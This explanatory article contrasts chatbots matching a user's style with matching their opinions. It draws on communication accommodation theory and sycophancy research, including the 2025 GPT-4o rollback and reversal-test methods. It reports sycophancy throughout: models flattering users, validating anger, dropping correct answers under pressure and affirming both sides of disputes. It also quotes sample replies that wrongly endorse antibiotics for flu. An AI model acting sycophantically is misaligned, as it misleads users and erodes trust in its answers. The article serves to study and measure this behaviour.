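# Style matching and opinion matching in chatbots: what is measured and what users perceive

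## What it means for a chatbot to match its user

A chatbot can match its user in style or in opinion. In style matching, it adopts the user's manner of writing, including formality, message length, word choice, and how much anger or cheer the messages express. In opinion matching, its factual claims, verdicts and advice come out closer to the user's views than they otherwise would. In everyday talk, people call both "mirroring", along with warmth and compliments. But a common view treats copying tone as ordinary good manners and copying opinion as a fault, sycophancy, and that view only makes sense if one can tell the two apart.

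In the 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles and several colleagues began to ask why people change their accent, pace or vocabulary depending on whom they are talking to. Their work grew into communication accommodation theory. *New directions for, and panaceas arising from, Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles, Markowitz and Clementson, 2025) presents the theory as an account of when, how and why people adjust to one another in conversation, or don't, and how their partners respond. Accommodation is the general term for this adjustment. Convergence means becoming more like one's partner in some feature of communication, and divergence means becoming less like them, as when someone strengthens a regional accent in front of an outsider.

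Convergence is usually selective. A speaker can slow down to a partner's pace but keep her own accent. *Mind the Style* (2026), a paper on how a chatbot's manner affects the people who use it, describes the same selectiveness when people adjust to machines. Matching tends to go with rapport, but according to *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025), accommodation that seems insincere can count against the speaker. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005) explain in *Communication Accommodation Theory* that the theory treats communication in both objective and subjective terms. The matching that an analyst measures in a transcript can therefore differ from what the people in the conversation perceive.

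### One message, four replies

Take, as a standing example, a message from someone who is ill and angry:

> are you KIDDING me. ive got the flu, i feel like death, and my doctor wont give me antibiotics. flus an infection, antibiotics kill infections, how is this hard?? she just couldnt be bothered

The message contains a factual mistake, since a virus causes flu and antibiotics work only on bacteria. Its verdict on the doctor is more open to argument, because she may have been right about the drug and still brusque. A chatbot could answer in the user's manner or in a quite different one, and it could agree with the user's view or not, which gives four possible replies.

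- The casual yes matches both style and opinion: "ugh, are you serious?? flu's an infection, antibiotics kill infections, it's really not that hard. she couldn't be bothered. go find a doctor who'll actually write the prescription"
- The casual no matches style only: "ugh, the flu AND no meds, what a day. she's right tho. flu's a virus and antibiotics only kill bacteria, so they'd do literally nothing. ask her about antivirals, those can help if you start early"
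- The formal yes matches opinion only: "Influenza is an infection, and antibiotics are the appropriate treatment for infections. The refusal suggests that your doctor did not give the matter sufficient attention. Another physician should be able to provide the prescription."
- The formal no matches neither: "A virus causes influenza, and antibiotics act only on bacteria, so they would not help. Your doctor's refusal was sound practice and does not suggest a lack of effort. You could ask about antiviral medicine, which works best early in the illness."

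The casual replies share the lower-case letters, the "ugh" and the annoyance. The two replies that say yes make the same medical error and would send the user on the same pointless errand. The formal one is worded almost nothing like the user's message, so anyone looking only for a copied tone would miss it.

A chatbot can match a user's style or opinions only in part. Suppose a user writes an informal, angry message that gets a medical fact wrong and says the doctor couldn't be bothered. A reply could copy the informality but not the anger, or it could copy both. Copying both is tone mirroring, the part of style matching that concerns formality and emotional register. A reply could also correct the medical claim and still agree that the doctor couldn't be bothered.

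The casual no sounds like a friend taking the user's side, even though it tells the user that the doctor was right. In this case that seems a good thing. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion by voice chatbots, raises the less comfortable possibility that a model could sound aligned with the user while advancing positions that challenge the user's beliefs. It could then influence the user without their recognising it.

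### Warmth, praise and agreement

Warmth is a friendly, caring manner, which may or may not resemble the user's own. "I'm so sorry, that sounds miserable, and I hope you can get some rest" is a warm reply to the flu message, but it matches the user's style poorly because the user is furious and the reply is gentle. Matching a curt user would mean being curt. Warmth and style matching are easy to confuse because many people who write to chatbots are friendly, and with a friendly user both produce much the same reply. An experiment that makes a chatbot warmer for everybody therefore changes something other than how closely it matches each person.

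Praise is another distinct behaviour. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a positive evaluation of the user's attributes, performance or products. By that definition, "That is a brilliant insight" is praise because it evaluates the user's thinking, while "I understand why you feel that way" is not, because it only acknowledges an emotion. A chatbot can also praise a user while disagreeing with them. For example, adding "What a sharp question" before the formal no would leave the medical information correct.

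Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Vennemeyer and colleagues give the example of solving 5 + 5, where applause may be right for a child but would be absurd for a mathematics professor. They compared the praise in models' replies with an estimate of how much the user's contribution and expected ability warranted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its responses to moral reasoning and 0.3% of its responses to chemistry questions. Models seem to overpraise mostly on questions without a checkable answer. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate rests on human judgements about which reasonable people differ, but where they drew the line is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

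A chatbot agrees with a user when its reply endorses what the user claimed. The reply can do this without warmth or praise, as a formal "yes" does.

Tone and opinion are harder to tell apart when a reply expresses emotion. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is furious with a colleague and a chatbot that answers "You're absolutely right to be that angry". The reply sounds sympathetic and echoes the user's mood, but it also asserts that the colleague's conduct justified the anger, which the chatbot has no way of knowing. The "ugh" in the casual no expresses exasperation like the user's without asserting that anybody deserved it. One can usually separate tone from opinion by asking whether the reply makes a claim that could be false or unfair. This test can miss some cases, because a chatbot that sounds indignant along with its user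 may suggest that indignation is justified without ever stating it.

### What counts as sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant has a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions similar to Cambridge's, which describes insincere praise of the rich or powerful, usually to get some advantage from them. A chatbot doesn't stand to gain in this way, so Du and colleagues trace its sycophancy to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. Most researchers now treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, regardless of its cause.

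A workable definition of sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user because it pleases them rather than because it is warranted. One way to test what shaped a reply is to ask what the chatbot would have told a user with the opposite view. If it agrees with a user who thinks a doctor should prescribe antibiotics for flu, but would also have agreed with one who complained that a doctor was pushing them, then its reply depended on the user's opinion rather than the medical evidence.

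This is also why agreement alone shows so little. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with arithmetic in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model says "6", that is genuine agreement, but if the user believes it is 5 and the model says "5", the model may be sycophantic or may have got the subtraction wrong. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had suggested an answer. Both yeses in the flu example are open to the same doubt, because a chatbot that was wrong about antibiotics would have said yes to anyone.

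In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue by stating or implying a belief, preference, assumption or self-image. The reply must shift toward that cue. The shift must also damage what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction, leaving a premise unexamined or sounding surer than the evidence allows. They add that politeness, a friendly tone or an adapted style does not by itself meet the second condition. By this rule the casual no is not sycophantic, and the formal yes and the casual yes are equally suspect. Li and colleagues have tried the rule on only 48 items so far, so how consistently people can apply it is still uncertain. It also works best when the exchange involves a fact or an argument.

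Many of the questions people bring to chatbots, such as whether they treated a friend badly, can't be answered from a reference book. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, introduced the term social sycophancy for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image, which can happen even when the chatbot rejects what the user explicitly claimed. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did nothing wrong and their actions make sense. The reply contradicts the user but tells them what they hoped to hear. In the flu case, the equivalent might be "You know your own body, and you were right to stand up for yourself", which endorses no claim about antibiotics but still leaves the user feeling vindicated.

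*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for this broader kind of sycophancy, builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the value people draw from their self-image. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, which a chatbot can provide by empathising or agreeing, or by hedging and avoiding anything hurtful. Researchers generally judge what is excessive by comparing chatbots with people. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, eleven models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit voters are no moral authority and may well be harsher than a friend would be, but 51% is high for posts chosen because the community had voted against the poster.

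The choice of definition affects what researchers study and how models rank. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models openly giving way on checkable facts, while only one dealt with implicit deference to a user's traits, such as lowering the standard of feedback to suit the person. On SycEval, a benchmark they cite that measures resistance to factual pushback, Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested, but it was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

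Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after the user pushed back scored highest, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, and shifting to match the user's stance on an interpersonal conflict scored 1.34. Mirroring the user's communication style scored −0.27, close to neutral but slightly non-sycophantic. The averages fit the common view fairly well, but individual experts disagreed a good deal. The survey also covered only how researchers use the word "sycophantic" and did not measure how style matching affects users.

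### Why chatbots do both

Chatbots match their users partly because developers first train the language model, the program underneath a chatbot, to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of writing. Much of that writing consists of people answering each other and adapting to each other as they do. An irritable lower-case message on a forum tends to draw an irritable lower-case answer, so a model that continues the message will tend to keep its tone and style. It will probably keep some of the assumptions too, since people who write to each other in the same places often think alike.

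The rest comes from training on human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developers update the model to make highly rated responses more likely. One signal can be whether users like the answer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thinks this helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The small group of users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. An earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem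 to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode also shows how easily people confuse matching a user's style with agreeing with the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the standing instructions that OpenAI gave the model before and after its first attempt at a fix. The old instructions were to adapt to the user's "tone and preference" and to "match the user's vibe". The new ones were to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid ungrounded flattery. OpenAI was thus trying to fix a model that agreed too much partly by changing instructions about style. Willison at first blamed the "vibe" line, but later added that, according to OpenAI, it had not caused the problem.

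Mirroring a user's tone is commonly seen as harmless rapport, and mirroring their opinion as sycophancy. The remaining questions are whether this view is right and whether users can tell the two kinds of mirroring apart. For example, the person with the flu, reading the casual yes, might notice that the chatbot had simply agreed with them, or only that it seemed to understand.

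## What speakers do, what they intend and what listeners perceive

In human conversation, too, people misjudge how closely they match each other. *Psychological and linguistic parameters of speech accommodation theory* (Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire, 1982) reported a series of studies in which speakers seemed to diverge while trying to converge. As Gallois and colleagues recount, the striking cases were pairs of unequal status. The higher-status speakers slowed down and their accents became less standard, while the lower-status speakers sped up and became more standard. Measurements showed that the partners were diverging, but both thought they were converging.

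Thakerar and colleagues needed separate terms for what speakers intend, what they do and what they think they are doing. Earlier research had mostly assumed that all three were the same.

### Intention, behaviour and belief

Psychological accommodation is a speaker's intention to move closer to a partner or keep their distance. Linguistic accommodation is what happens in the speech, which can go against that intention. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) gives the example of a job candidate who wants to get on with an interviewer. Copying the interviewer would mean asking the questions and directing the conversation, which would probably go badly, so the candidate tries to come closer by speaking differently from the interviewer. Another chapter of the same book, *The "Dark Side" of CAT* (CAT is the theory's abbreviation), describes the reverse case (Giles, 2016).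 People who mimic someone to mock them converge in their speech, but their motive is disrespect.

Thakerar and colleagues distinguished objective from subjective linguistic accommodation. Objective accommodation is a shift toward or away from the partner that a third party can measure. Subjective accommodation is a shift that someone in the conversation believes is taking place.

Accounts of the theory differ on whose belief counts. Giles, Coupland and Coupland (1991), in *Communication, context, and consequence*, include speakers' beliefs about themselves and about others. Giles and Ogay (2007), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, apply the term to how the addressee perceives the behaviour. The difference matters because the speakers in the 1982 finding misjudged their own speech, whereas chatbot users are judging the chatbot's replies. The finding makes it plausible that users misjudge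 chatbots, but is not direct evidence that they do.

### How both speakers could be wrong

The researchers measured speech rate and details of pronunciation such as the glottal stop, the catch in the throat that some English speakers use in place of the final "t" in "what". According to Giles and colleagues, the partners sounded similar at first, but each then shifted toward how they believed the other spoke. Those beliefs came from stereotypes that high-status people talk fast with a standard accent and low-status people don't.

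For example, suppose both partners start at 150 words a minute. The junior partner assumes that senior people talk at 190 and speeds up to 165. The senior partner assumes that junior people talk at 110 and slows to 135. Each has cut the gap they imagine from 40 words a minute to 25, but the real gap has grown from zero to 30.

This changed the theory, which had originally proposed that speakers converge on their partner's speech. After 1982, Gallois and colleagues explain, the theory held that speakers converge on their stereotype of that speech. The theory had also explained convergence by the wish for approval, on the assumption that similarity attracts. Thakerar and colleagues proposed that people also converge to make themselves easier to understand. With either motive, speakers can only aim at their own idea of their partner. They may also aim at how they think their partner expects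 them to talk.

Expectations affect what people hear, so a stereotype can survive a conversation in which both people can hear each other. Giles and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners who believed speakers were competent heard their accents as more standard than they were. In another, the more people wanted someone's approval, the more that person's voice sounded to them like their own. A junior partner could therefore hear the senior partner's speech as more standard than it was, and take this as confirmation of the stereotype.

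Overshooting can happen in the same way. Giles describes a study in which women and men swore at about the same rate when talking with their own sex, but women swore more than men in mixed conversations, presumably because the women expected men to swear more than men actually do.

I doubt that speech complementarity explains the 1982 result. The theory uses this term for cases where two people expect to talk differently, as doctors and patients do, and both can be comfortable with the difference. If the unequal pairs had been playing such roles, they would presumably have exaggerated them, and the junior partner would have sounded more junior.

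 The speakers in these studies did the opposite, each moving toward the stereotype of the other's position, which fits a mistaken guess better.

Later work supports the theory that status drives vocal accommodation. In *Status and Vocal Accommodation in Small Groups*, Dippong randomly assigned the members of two-person task groups to a higher- or lower-status position and measured how their voices adjusted. The results are less relevant to the gap found in 1982 between the measured shift and what the speakers believed.

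A wrong guess about someone can also lead them to confirm it. In a study that Giles and colleagues discuss, men talked over an intercom to women they believed to be attractive or unattractive. The women they believed to be attractive came across as livelier and more outgoing. Giles and colleagues suggest that the men may have started talking in the lively way they expected to hear, and that the women converged on it. This is speculation, because Giles and colleagues had no data on the speech itself. If it is right, two people can end up well matched because one of them began with a false belief.

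### Four combinations of measurement and belief

Crossing objective with subjective accommodation gives four combinations. The examples below come from studies of human speakers.

| | Believed convergence | Believed divergence |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured convergence** | West Indian immigrants in a British city tried to talk like their white neighbours, and succeeded | Catalan speakers answered Castilian speakers in Castilian, and the Castilian speakers felt shut out |
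| **Measured divergence** | Partners of unequal status moved toward stereotypes of each other | Flemish students switched from English to Flemish after a French-speaking Belgian insulted their group |

The Flemish case is the simplest because the students almost certainly knew which language they were speaking. They had been speaking English, a neutral choice, with a man who had a French accent. When he demeaned the Flemish, about half of them switched to Flemish, but only if the experimenter had stressed group membership and they already knew that the man was hostile to Flemish aims. In a follow-up, he asked the insulting question in French, and nearly all of them switched.

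The immigrants thought they were converging on local speech, and listeners could not tell them from local whites. But the white residents didn't hear this as convergence. The immigrants had adopted the neighbourhood's working-class speech, which the white residents were trying to lose. The case belongs in the top right of the table when judged by what those residents perceived.

In 1991, Giles and colleagues had no empirical example of speakers who become more like their partner while believing they are becoming less like them. Such speakers do seem hard to find. Examples of this mismatch are easier to find if listeners' beliefs also count, and those are the beliefs of most interest for chatbots.

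The Catalan example comes from the anthropologist Kathryn Woolard, who reported in 1989 on a norm that people should speak Catalan only with other Catalans. Castilian speakers who tried to use it often got a reply in Castilian. Giles and Ogay class the reply as objective convergence because it is in the listener's own language, but the speaker meant to keep the listener out, and the listener felt it as a clear act of divergence. The classification is arguable because it depends on what the reply is compared with. An analyst who compared it only with the previous sentence, which was in Catalan, would record a mismatch.

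Something similar happened in Montreal shops in the 1970s. French Canadian customers sometimes used fluent English to ask English-speaking assistants for a French-speaking one. Their fluency made it plain that they didn't need help with English, and they were matching the assistant's language while rejecting the assistant. Giles and colleagues rely on informal observation, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. The listener had less to work out than in the Catalan case, because the Montreal customers stated their preference, whereas a Castilian speaker who didn't know the local norm might have taken the reply for a courtesy.

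The table omits listeners who don't notice a shift at all. A listener can miss a shift that is clear in a transcript without believing that the speaker has moved away. For chatbots, this may matter more than cases where the listener perceives the opposite of what the speaker did.

Listeners who do notice a shift may still dislike it. The theory calls a shift overaccommodation when the listener feels it goes too far, and underaccommodation when the listener feels it falls short. For example, some nurses used baby talk with groups of elderly residents regardless of each resident's abilities. Residents who managed well on their own found it demeaning, while some who were much less able found it comforting. In Singapore, hotel staff used what they took to be educated English to make a good impression, and guests sometimes mistook it for coldness. Giles explains that the staff were matching a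 stereotype of educated English rather than the way people actually spoke.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Objective accommodation can easily be measured in chatbot conversations, because they leave transcripts. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) measured accommodation by both users and GPT-4o in 1,319 English conversations. They used function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which carry style more than subject matter. The model adapted strongly in its first reply, after a single user message, and then levelled off. Users adapted more slowly, converging in their use of pronouns over later turns.

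Researchers can also study the user's side of subjective accommodation with chatbots by asking users what they perceived. In *Communication accommodation theory in quantitative research*, Fowler, Gasiorek and Giles (2025) found that studies had measured the theory's main concepts inconsistently, so they developed a standard questionnaire. One form covers the partner's behaviour, and another covers the respondent's own. A user could fill in the first form about a chatbot, although researchers would need to check that the questions still work when the partner is a machine.

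It is less clear what the second form would measure if a chatbot filled it in. A chatbot could write "I tried to match your tone" whether or not its earlier replies had matched anything. The speaker's belief about its own speech, which was half of the puzzle in 1982, therefore has no secure counterpart in a chatbot. Comparing the sentence with the transcript would test whether the claim is accurate, but not whether the chatbot believes it.

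Of the three, intention is the most doubtful in a chatbot. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory: A theory in an evolving digital world*, ask whether robots could develop self-reflection or even consciousness, and leave the question open. Much of a chatbot's matching can be described without an answer, because people's intentions shape it. OpenAI intended convergence when it instructed its model to match the user's "vibe", though as a general policy rather than toward a particular user. A user who asks for short, casual answers also intends it. Giles and Gardikiotis draw on a related distinction between personalisation, in which the system adapts covertly, and customisation, in which users choose the settings. If a chatbot adopts a casual tone unprompted, the user may assume it always talks that way, whereas a user who chose the tone knows the reason for it.

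Users may also attribute an intention where there is none. In human conversation, people judge convergence partly by the motive they see behind it. According to Giles and Ogay, listeners consider whether the speaker has the skill to adapt, how much effort it took, and what outside pressure the speaker was under. These criteria are hard to apply to a chatbot, which can switch register with almost no effort and whose developers may have trained it to please. People may still give it credit for effort. In one experiment that Giles and Gardikiotis describe, people rated social robots that overaccommodated more favourably than robots that underaccommodated, possibly because they saw overaccommodation as a sign of effort.

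Where a person relies on a stereotype of their partner, a chatbot relies on what its model infers about the user from the conversation and from patterns in its training data. It can copy lower-case letters directly from the message, but it has to guess how much medicine the user knows, or whether an angry user wants it to share their anger. The flu message might come from a teenager or from an accountant typing with a fever, and an answer written for a child would suit neither. A chatbot can make this kind of mistake even with the user's actual words, just as the partners in 1982 did even though they could hear each other well. If users gradually adopt the chatbot's style over a long conversation, a poor first guess could later look like a good match.

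### A theory built mainly on style

Communication accommodation theory is much less informative about opinions. In 1982 Thakerar and colleagues described its purpose as explaining shifts in "people's speech styles". Giles and colleagues' 1991 list of converging features has eleven entries, including speech rate, pauses, loudness, gesture and posture. One entry covers opinions, alongside jokes and solidarity, but it seems to concern people expressing opinions at similar rates rather than coming to hold the same ones.

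Studies that consider opinions often use them to help explain a change in style. In two studies from around 1970, people who thought they had similar attitudes and personalities matched the length of each other's pauses more closely than people who thought they differed. If a similar link holds for chatbots, users who notice that a chatbot matches their style might assume that it shares their opinions, but these studies tested only the effect of perceived similarity on style.

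The theory partly covers what people say as well as how they say it. People learning Welsh stressed their Welshness in what they said when a speaker with a very English accent questioned them, even in answer to a neutral question. Giles and colleagues suggest that speakers may create distance in a range of ways, from altering a few vowels, through disagreeing openly, to walking out.

That is a reasonable way to describe a quarrel, but it leaves out whether the disagreement is correct. Unlike a speech rate, the claim that antibiotics cure flu can be true or false. Accommodation theory can describe the casual no as close to the user in style and distant in content, and the formal yes as the reverse, but judging which reply gives the user good advice requires medical facts from outside the conversation.

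## How style matching and opinion matching are measured

Researchers usually measure style matching in text by comparing how often the two speakers use function words. The standard measure is the language style matching score, or LSM. For one class of words it is

LSM = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that belong to the class. If pronouns make up 12% of the user's words and 9% of the chatbot's, the difference is 3, the sum is 21, and the score is 1 − 3/21, or about 0.86. Identical rates give 1. If only one of the two speakers uses the class at all, the score is 0.

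*Exploring Self-Identified Counseling Expertise in Online Support Forums* (2021) applies the formula to nine classes: articles, prepositions, conjunctions, negations, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, and quantifiers such as "some" and "many". Researchers often average the nine scores into one. A high average isn't necessarily good, since the same paper cites one study in which better counselling sessions had higher LSM and another in which they had lower.

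The average can also hide differences between word classes. In the flu message, personal pronouns are 7 of the user's 34 words. The casual "no" scores 0.70 on this class and the formal "no" scores 0.52, as expected. On articles, the formal reply scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.83. Averaging the two classes puts the casual reply slightly ahead, at 0.76 against 0.71. These scores depend on few words, since the user wrote only two articles, so LSM is more trustworthy for long conversations than for single messages.

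The nine classes leave out much of what makes the casual no sound like the user, including the lower-case letters, the slang and the exasperation. LSM does pick up some formality. According to *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023), articles and prepositions are more common in formal writing, and pronouns are less common. But measuring tone mirroring requires a separate measure of emotion, such as readers' ratings.

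### Similarity without adjustment

If pronouns make up 9% of a chatbot's words with every user, it will score 0.86 with a user at 12% and 1 with a user at 9%, without adapting to either. *Mimicry Is Presidential* (2015), a study of American presidential debates, distinguishes similarity between two speakers from a change in one speaker's own style. To detect a change, researchers need a baseline for what the speaker would have written otherwise.

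One possible baseline is a stranger's message. *Who Accommodates Whom?* compared each GPT-4o reply with its own user's previous message and with a random user's message. The replies were closer to their own user's messages by 0.068 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. The users' messages were closer to their own chatbot's by 0.037. The researchers measured both directions because if a chatbot copies its user, the user's next message will resemble the chatbot's even if the user hasn't adjusted.

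Another baseline is the speaker's usual behaviour. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measures convergence as how often a speaker uses a feature right after the partner has used it, minus how often the speaker uses it in general. If a chatbot uses a negation in 40% of all its replies but in 55% of its replies to messages containing one, its convergence on negations is 0.15. In real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, the chatbot converged more than its users in every language. In English, the averages for function words were 0.068 for the chatbot and 0.035 for users, who converged about as much as people do with each other. The two methods use different scales, but by both measures the chatbot adapts roughly twice as much as the user.

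Neither baseline removes the effect of topic. People discussing the same bug will write more like each other than like a stranger asking for a poem.

### Comparing a model with the person it replaced

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (*Do language models accommodate their users?*, 2025) dealt with much of this problem by comparing a model's reply with what a person had said at the same point in the same conversation. They took two-person English dialogues from three collections: everyday conversations from a language-learning dataset, film scripts, and radio interviews. From the sixth turn onward, a model replaced one of the speakers. They measured how closely each of the model's lines resembled the other speaker's previous line, and did the same for the original human line and a random line from the same collection for comparison.

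They tested sixteen models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Half were pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and half were instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests as a chatbot does. Testing sixteen models on three collections gave 48 comparisons for each feature. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models' lines were significantly closer to the previous line than each baseline was.

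| Feature | Closer than a random line | Closer than the human line |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Function words (LSM) | 44 of 48 | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the class |
| Proper nouns repeated | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Words repeated in general | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

The models nearly always matched the conversation to some degree, often more than humans do. Instruction-tuned models generally matched it less than pretrained ones, except that they repeated more proper nouns.

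Some of this apparent convergence may have little to do with the other speaker. The largest pretrained Llama model used fewer quantifiers than people did, whether or not the previous line contained one. Since most lines contain no quantifiers, a model that rarely uses them will match most lines. By contrast, the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than people did, so it appeared to converge less.

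Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, reanalysed the everyday conversations for grammar. Every instruction-tuned model reused more of the previous line's grammatical patterns than the human had, and more than its pretrained version did, which at first seems to contradict the earlier result. But instruction-tuned models also write replies with more grammatical structure, which gives more chances for a match. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the instruction-tuned models reused less than the pretrained ones. The total overlap probably better reflects what a user encounters, while the adjusted figure better shows whether the model is adapting.

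These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they completed other people's dialogues in replies of at most 40 tokens (word pieces). The more recent papers use more natural conversations but no newer models. Blevins's ChatGPT transcripts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and *Who Accommodates Whom?* studied mainly GPT-4o. The chatbots of late 2026 could converge either more or less than these did.

### Style measures that pick up opinion

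Two of the four features in the table, repeated words and repeated proper nouns, are poor measures for separating style from opinion. A reply may repeat the name of a drug simply because it is about that drug. Eberstadt found that replies from all sixteen models were closer to the previous line in vocabulary and meaning than people's replies were, but declined to call this convergence in the strict sense, because it mixes accommodation with repeating the topic.

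Opinion affects the measurement in the same way. Each figure below is the share of distinct words in a flu reply that also appear in the user's message, ignoring capitals and apostrophes.

| Reply | Words shared with the user |
|---|---|
| Casual yes | 54% |
| Formal yes | 35% |
| Casual no | 21% |
| Formal no | 10% |

The formal yes has more word overlap with the user's message than the casual no does, although it sounds nothing like the user, because endorsing a claim usually means restating it. A researcher who used word overlap to measure style could therefore find that style matching goes with agreement only because agreement itself raises word overlap.

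Function words are safer, but what is being said can still affect them. In Blevins's English data, the chatbot's convergence on negations was 0.213, about three times its average for function words. If a user asks why something doesn't work, a useful answer will probably repeat the negation. Negations are also an ordinary way to disagree. It would be sensible to report them separately, or to leave them out when testing whether style and opinion matching vary together.

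### The reversal test

The simplest way to measure opinion matching is to count how often a model agrees with the user. In a widely used set of questions by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between fixed answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the score as the rate of mirrored opinion. But a model can mirror a user by coincidence. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used 300 of the political questions, with 159 liberal users and 141 conservative ones. A model that always chose the liberal answer would match 53% of these users.

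The reversal test avoids this by asking the same question with opposite stated views. Researchers pick one position, measure how often the model endorses it to users who say they support it and to users who say they oppose it, and subtract the second rate from the first.

In an invented example, researchers ask two chatbots whether a town should close its high street to cars. Each chatbot gets the question 100 times from users who favour closure and 100 times from users who oppose it. Chatbot A endorses closure 80 times for supporters and 30 times for opponents, a difference of 50 points. Chatbot B endorses it 85 times for supporters and 80 times for opponents, a difference of 5 points. A is more sycophantic because its answers depend more on the user's opinion. Testing only supporters would have made B look more sycophantic, since B agreed with them more often.

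A version in which the user states no view provides a useful baseline. If A endorses closure 60 times out of 100 in that version, its endorsement rate rises 20 points for supporters and falls 30 points for opponents. Researchers should also count replies that take no position, because a chatbot may avoid contradicting its user by answering vaguely.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran this kind of test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with 25 topics. The model had a steady preference for books over films. It agreed 90% of the time with users who preferred books, which would look sycophantic on its own, but disagreed about as often with users who preferred films. On cats and dogs, it agreed with both sides. Seven topics followed that pattern, with average agreement of 93%, while the model almost never endorsed plain falsehoods such as a flat Earth.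 Researchers have also tested how models respond to each side of a personal quarrel. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, cite earlier work in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in roughly half of the paired cases.

It can be hard to write a convincing opposite for a personal story. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) instead changed whose story it was. They showed seven models the same Reddit post, once as a stranger's account to comment on and once as the user's own message, and scored only the verdict, not politeness or empathy. When the story was the user's, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of the criticisms they had made of the stranger. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers asked for a comment on the stranger's conduct but sent the user's post with no request. A model might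 reasonably be slower to judge someone who hasn't asked for a judgement.

Researchers also commonly measure a chatbot's action endorsement rate, which is how often it approves of what its user did, usually compared with a human standard. Scales on which users rate a chatbot's sycophancy measure how sycophantic those users perceive it to be.

### Holding the evidence constant

Chatbot A's 50-point difference indicates sycophancy only if both groups of users gave equally good reasons. If the supporters say that takings rose when a neighbouring town closed its high street, and the opponents say only that they hate the idea, a sensible adviser would answer them differently. A fair test puts the same facts in both messages and changes only the conclusion the user draws.

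Personal details can be evidence too. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests which give the user a made-up persona may confuse sycophancy with personalisation. For example, a user who opposes closure and mentions being unable to walk far has told the chatbot something relevant. The wording of the opinion also needs to match on both sides. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far models' agreement shifted between positive and negative pressure, and found larger shifts when the user sounded more committed to the claim. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something.

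Even an opinion given without reasons carries some information, because people are often right. To account for this, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability a model gives for an outcome in three cases: when nobody has given an opinion, when an unnamed person expects the outcome, and when the user expects it. Suppose the answers are 50%, 60% and 75%. The first 10 points could be a reasonable response to learning that someone holds the view. The other 15 appear only when that person is the user, so *BASIL* counts them as sycophancy. The method needs no correct answer, so it works for moral questions. It is less convincing when users know more than a stranger would, as they do about their own symptoms.

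A model can also score well on a sycophancy test because it rarely accepts corrections of any kind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's original answer. The original answer was right in half the cases and the claim was right in the other half. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But when the claim came from a more credible source, such as a textbook or an expert, Sonnet adopted it in 98% of cases and Opus in only 27%, so Opus was rejecting correct claims as well as wrong ones.

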